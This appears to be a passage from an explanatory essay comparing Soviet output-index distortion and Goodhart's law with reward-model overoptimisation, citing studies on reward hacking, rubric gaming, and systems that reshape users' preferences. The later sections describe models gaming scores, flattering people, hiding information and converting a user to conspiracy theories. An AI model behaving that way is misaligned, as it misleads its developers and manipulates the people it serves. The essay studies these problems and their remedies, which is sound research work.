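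Some scholars, including Khanin, preferred the lowest estimates because they distrusted elaborate corrections to poor data. Harrison argues that a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Hodgman based his machinery index on only 23 products and mostly ignored improvements in them. Moorsteen followed 191 products and tried to adjust for quality. For example, when a new tractor was twice as heavy and twice as powerful as the one it replaced, he counted it as two of the old ones.

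Harrison makes a good case for Moorsteen's figures, but their accuracy depends on what the records contain. Soviet documents usually listed a machine's size and power but not how long it lasted or how much fuel it used. These unrecorded qualities probably got worse during the first five-year plan, from 1928 to 1932, and improved later.

The plan prices of new products may not even have been too high for an index based on 1926/27. As Hicks argued, the right price for a product before it exists is its reservation price, which is above the price at which it first sells. A plan price was too high only if inflation since 1926 had pushed the selling price above the reservation price. The economist Peter Wiles joked that Soviet statisticians "did better than they knew" by overvaluing new goods.

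This defence works for a product that buyers wanted, such as a first tractor, but not for a relabelled lathe, since nobody would pay extra for it while the old one was on sale. Because of shortages, Soviet buyers took whatever they could get, so their purchases couldn't show which products they wanted and which were only relabelled. Nutter compared the exercise to measuring "how much a caterpillar grows when it turns into a butterfly".

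### Why machinery looked accurate before the war

Moorsteen's data imply that machinery output rose 13-fold between 1928 and 1937, more than the tenfold rise in the corrected official index. This is surprising because machinery had the most new products, so one would expect it to have the most hidden inflation.

Harrison attributes this to price movements. Current machinery prices were stable or falling before the war, so new machines did not enter the index at inflated prices. Prices in consumer industries rose sharply, but the plan prices of older goods did not change. Machinery therefore made up a growing share of the total. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50 percent of industrial output at plan prices, but only 35 percent at current prices. If these branches then grew 30 percent and the rest of industry 5 percent, total growth would be 17.5 percent at plan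 prices and about 13.8 percent at current prices.

The same rules could also make growth look too slow. During the war, mass production cut the prices of existing weapons by more than half. New weapons entered the index at the new low prices, while older models stayed in it at their old high prices, so the index gave too little weight to the weapons whose output was growing fastest. Officially, defence production in 1944 was 3.1 times its 1940 level, but an independent estimate put it at 3.9 times.

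### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists disagreed about whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people would hold. His research suggested that they could. The Bank concluded that it could control the money supply by changing interest rates, and in 1971 it dropped its direct limits on bank lending.

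Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Banks began competing for deposits by offering such high interest that some customers could apparently profit by borrowing from a bank and redepositing the money. The Bank's preferred measure of the money supply included these deposits, so it grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. A narrower measure continued to behave as expected.

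Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the measure that failed worst was usually the one the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he turned this into a joking footnote saying that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularity may be real, but it depends on the institutions in place when researchers collected the data.

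Soviet factories are a more direct example of Goodhart's law, as people now use it, than British banks, because the factories' bonuses depended on the output index itself. Nobody was paying the banks to increase the money supply. Their behaviour changed because the rules on lending had changed, although Goodhart's critics blamed loose monetary policy instead.

The law predicts that a target will fail, but not where it will fail. The Soviet index was weakest in how it valued new and improved products. Officials could check whether a factory had raised the price of a familiar product, and they kept those prices under control. Harrison matched 32 basic products in the price lists of 1928 and 1935 and found that their plan prices had, if anything, fallen slightly. But only the factory knew what a new product cost to make, and neither the factory nor the planners had good evidence of what it was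 worth.

In *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, Harrison and Kim (2006) report a similar pattern for later decades. They measure hidden inflation as official growth minus the CIA's estimate of real growth.

| Branch, 1951–87 | CIA estimate of annual growth | Official annual growth | Hidden inflation, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 5.6% | 11.2% | 5.6 |
| Chemicals | 7.8% | 10.6% | 2.8 |
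| Light industry | 4.3% | 5.4% | 1.1 |
| Electric power | 8.1% | 8.9% | 0.8 |
| Fuels | 5.5% | 5.6% | 0.1 |

A ton of coal or a kilowatt-hour changes little from one decade to the next, while a machine can change completely. Over 36 years, the gap for machinery compounds to a factor of about six.

Some of that gap may be the CIA's error. Michael Boretsky argued in 1987 that its analysts had missed real improvements in Soviet products, much as the Boskin Commission thought American statisticians had missed improvements in consumer goods. Overcounting by Soviet factories and undercounting by the CIA would both produce the largest gaps in the branches where products changed most. The figures are therefore better evidence of where the index was weak than of how far factories exploited that weakness.

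Tighter rules for familiar products could not close this gap, and they made new products a more attractive way to meet a target. An optimiser rewarded for real output would have the same incentive if it supplied the evidence on how much better its own products were.

### Ireland in 2015

A measure of output can also jump when nobody is trying to raise it. In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that GDP had grown 26.3 percent in 2015, compared with an earlier estimate of 7.8 percent. RTÉ (2016) reported that the changes behind the jump had not significantly increased employment.

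Khder et al. trace the revision to multinational companies that moved existing intangible assets to Ireland. Once an Irish subsidiary owns a patent, the income from it can count as Irish output, even if the product's inventors and makers all live elsewhere. According to the CSO, a very small number of companies caused the increase.

The Soviet index failed because nobody could reliably judge what new products were worth. In Ireland, the problem was deciding which country's output should include the income, and perfect information about prices and quality would not have solved it.

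An expert group recommended a second measure, modified gross national income (GNI\*). Ordinary gross national income already subtracts the profits that foreign owners earn in Ireland. But companies deduct depreciation, the yearly loss in value of their assets, before calculating profit, so the income that covers depreciation stays in the national total. According to CSO's *NIE 2016 FAQS*, GNI\* therefore also removes depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, along with the effect of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland.

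GNI\* was €189 billion in 2016 and GDP was €276 billion, according to The Irish Times' *CSO acknowledges problems with headline indicators*. The CSO continued to publish GDP under the usual international rules. Khder and colleagues want those rules to define more clearly who really owns intellectual property and the production that uses it.

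## Reward models optimised by machine learning

The score used to train a language model often comes from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The training algorithm adjusts the language model many times, each time in whatever direction raises the score. It can therefore exploit a faulty score without any plan to do so, whereas a Soviet factory had to launch a new product to exploit its output index.

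To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit the network so that

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being the one a human rater prefers, and a three-point lead raises that chance to 95 percent. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

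The reward model is a value proxy, and the training algorithm is the optimiser. Like a hedonic regression, a reward model learns from familiar cases and then estimates values for unfamiliar ones. It will score any text, including text unlike anything people judged, and training steers the language model towards such text whenever the score is high.

### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure carefully how optimising against a reward model affects quality. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against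 each smaller reward model and tracked the true reward.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the chance that the optimised model gives a particular answer, and Q the chance that the original model gives it, then

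KL = Σ P × log(P / Q)

added up over all possible answers. For best-of-n this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of KL, two curves fitted the results:

true reward = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

true reward = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
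|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, which here corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million answers. The small reward model's score keeps rising over this whole range.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

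*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The paper measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers.

These experiments leave out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. A person may pick an answer that looks right but is wrong, and a reward model that copied that person's judgements perfectly would make the same mistake.

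### Newer models and longer checklists

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If σ is the spread of true quality among answers, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given question, they prove that in a simple model the gain cannot exceed

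σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

When p is 1 percent, the gain is at most 2.5σ with a thousand comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 80 percent.

They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true reward. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, while M itself explained 57 percent. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns to data clearly diminish fast. They selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and have not yet tested the formula with human judges or full training runs.

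Developers now also train models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after such training. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in clinical consultation. Training raised the score for covering the listed items by five points, while a score for appropriateness, not used in training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports losses within a rubric, where some parts of the score fell systematically as the total rose.

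The judges in these comparisons were language models, which have their own biases. But the medical panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so weak judging probably does not explain the reversal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Overoptimisation is therefore still a problem for current methods, though the coefficients from 2022 cannot be used to predict when the losses begin.

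### Varieties of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. The table adds a basketball example from *Embedded Agency* (2019) and one from Gao and colleagues about long answers.

| Variety | How the link breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A team picks players by height alone and gets less skill than it expected |
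| Extremal | Scores move beyond the range where the old relationship held | Longer answers are better up to a point, but training goes far past it |
| Causal | Acting on the world changes the relationship itself | A company uses a model of wind speeds to place so many windmills that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

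The Soviet factories belong in the last row. The extremal variety is the closest to the index-number problem, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In the first, a simple formula fits well only because the data cover a narrow range, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Superlative indexes have this weakness, since they approximate people's tastes near one point. In the second, the world works differently beyond some boundary, so even a perfect description of the familiar region fails beyond that boundary.

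Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional errors and most of β to extremal ones. Ordinary noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score but does not normally make it fall. They did not expect adversarial effects because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

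### Thin and heavy tails

Noise can do more than slow the gain if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors are unrelated to quality. In the thin-tailed case, errors follow the same bell curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1.

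| Keep only answers that score above | Average quality, thin-tailed errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

If the errors in the scores have thin tails, half of any high score is real quality. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is far more likely than a quality of 100, so almost every answer that scores above 100 is an ordinary answer with a huge error. Choosing answers with higher and higher scores then improves quality a little at first, but the gain eventually vanishes.

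*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that optimising a score can lower quality. If the errors in the score follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text from an ordinary chat model, the larger one's scores looked thin-tailed. A search for text with undeservedly high scores also found little. Using the best result 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL of more than 13. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because no search can cover all possible texts.

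It also leaves unexplained why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, because thin-tailed errors unrelated to quality should never cause that. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly except those with a quality between -1 and 1, where its errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost any answer that scores 10 will be a middling one with an error of 9 or more, because a true quality of 10 is much rarer than such an error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies such effects without assuming that errors are independent of quality.

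### What the proxy leaves out

Even without noise, a score can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximise the sum of revenue and engagement alone.

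Suppose the system starts with little revenue or engagement and nothing can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measured value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because a small loss of diversity frees enough attention for a large gain in revenue. After the third row, each further unit of revenue is worth less than what is given up for it, but the measured value still rises. Optimisation therefore continues until diversity and well-being reach their minimum.

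Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any fixed proxy that omits an attribute, provided the system settles on a final state. If the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and trade-offs get steadily worse, there is no limit to how much worse off people can end up. The argument depends on competition for resources, so an omitted attribute that needs none of them need not suffer. But limited length and limited attention restrict how many good qualities an answer can have, and the medical models that covered more points but gave less appropriate advice fit the theory well.

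### Goals that refer to things that no longer exist

The website's designers at least know what diversity means before and after optimisation. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is about what happens when a system replaces the model of the world its designers used to define its goal. For example, the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature might be defined in terms of the motion of atoms. If the system then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, and the goal would then have no definite meaning.

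De Blanc proposes translating between the agent's old and new models. In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. His program searches for the translation that lets each model best predict the other's behaviour. This translation matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The new middle position corresponds about equally to the old second and third.

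That works because the corridor still has a right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand in the third position, the new fourth position would satisfy it fully and the new middle position by about half. Whether that is sensible depends on why someone wanted the agent in the third position, and the translation doesn't include that reason. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

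Economists meet the same difficulty when they price a video recorder for a shopper in 1893. A hedonic formula visibly fails when a new feature has no earlier price, but a reward model may hide the difficulty because it returns a number for every text.

### Systems that change their judges

People's standards can change too, and an AI system may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. The first one scores −100 by his original tastes, and each later one scores 100 by his new tastes. If showing him nothing scores 0, ten conspiracy theories score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his tastes at each moment, will therefore show him conspiracy theories and change his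 tastes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Three of them correspond closely to the three ways of measuring the cost of living when tastes change.

| Whose tastes count | Economic counterpart | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Index at original tastes | It locks in what people first wanted |
| The person at each moment | Chained index | It rewards making people easier to please |
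| The person at the end | Index at current tastes | It permits any influence that people end up approving |

A system that judges outcomes by a person's original tastes can still influence that person. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates every later day at −10.

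Training from human feedback most resembles the last row of the table, because people judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one reason models flatter people or hide information from them.

Making systems plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. A short-sighted system would not try to convert Bob, because doing so increases reward only over three or more steps. But it would use clickbait, which increases reward immediately and reduces trust later.

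They also propose allowing only behaviour that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. This test is cautious, much like calling a society richer only if it is richer by everyone's tastes. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

### Limits, uncertainty and fresh judgements

The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, either by capping the KL divergence from the original model or by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. The curves of Gao and colleagues are a good reason to stop early, and Aouad and colleagues add a rule for when to stop, in which the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a KL penalty produced no better true reward than ending training sooner, though they thought the result might depend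 on their settings.

KL is also a poor measure of danger. If errors have the heavy tail in the example above, a model could raise its average score by more than 10 at a KL of only 0.08 by giving answers that score over 1,000 1 percent of the time. With answers that score over a million, it could get the same rise by giving them once in 100,000 times, at a KL of 0.00015. Developers can cap the score, which removes the incentive to seek extreme scores. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap would teach an agent that trades shares to ignore rare, enormous gains and losses, which are real in trading.

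Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and would limit capability itself. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal tends to bring about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The right limit on capability avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, but it is difficult to know that limit in advance.

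Another remedy is to account for uncertainty about the goal by training several reward models and using the lowest score each answer receives. If three models score one answer 5, 5 and 5 and another 9, 8 and 2, the first ranks higher because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2. The second is marked down because disagreement between the models suggests an error. The method fails when the models share a mistake. If all three learned to favour longer answers, they will all give a rambling answer a high score. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others, who found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

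*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each step, so that the model never trains twice on the same list. This makes any single criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot add one that nobody wrote down. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts, and Xia and colleagues try to recover missing criteria from people's overall preferences. Both approaches address omissions more directly, as long as the people or models supplying the corrections detect what is missing.

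Fresh human judgements have the best theoretical support. In the website example, designers who could judge total value even roughly would change the measure at the third row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated small steps bring steady improvement under four conditions. People must always include in the measure the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. The system must waste nothing, change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and leave them free to change its goal.

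Gao and colleagues estimate what this is worth for reinforcement learning. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

βd × log k

to the true reward. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four or from four to eight, so each equal gain requires twice as many rounds. They derived this from their fitted curve and did not test it. New judgements also give no protection once a system has changed the judges. If developers ask Bob again after his conversion, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

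### How far the comparison with price indexes goes

Retraining a reward model resembles chaining a price index. Both replace one long extrapolation with many short ones, and both lose a fixed standard if tastes change along the way. People could approve every round of training and still dislike the cumulative change, just as every link in Wentworth's loop is a correct calculation.

But a chained index has a correction that a reward model lacks. When computers become abundant, their price falls, so the index gives less weight to each additional computer. Buyers cause this without anyone asking them what computers are worth. A reward model that gives a point for each extra paragraph keeps doing so past the hundredth, until developers collect new judgements.

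Economic theory can also bound an index's error. If tastes are homothetic, shared and unchanging, the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, and if the gap between them is wide, either could be far off. No comparable bounds exist for a reward model's score on unfamiliar text. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is only a rough substitute, because all the models can share the same error.

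However, reward models are easier to test than measures of real income. Researchers can use a larger model as a stand-in for the public, optimise as hard as they like, and see exactly where the true reward starts to fall. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century with a known measure of satisfaction to find where real income stopped tracking it.

Optimisation is also more likely to exploit errors in a reward model than shopping is to exploit errors in a price index. Shoppers who buy cheap computers are not trying to raise real GDP, so the index's errors affect the figures but don't guide what people buy. Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 answers selects the one the reward model scores highest, which will be the one it overrates most unless a better answer scores higher still.
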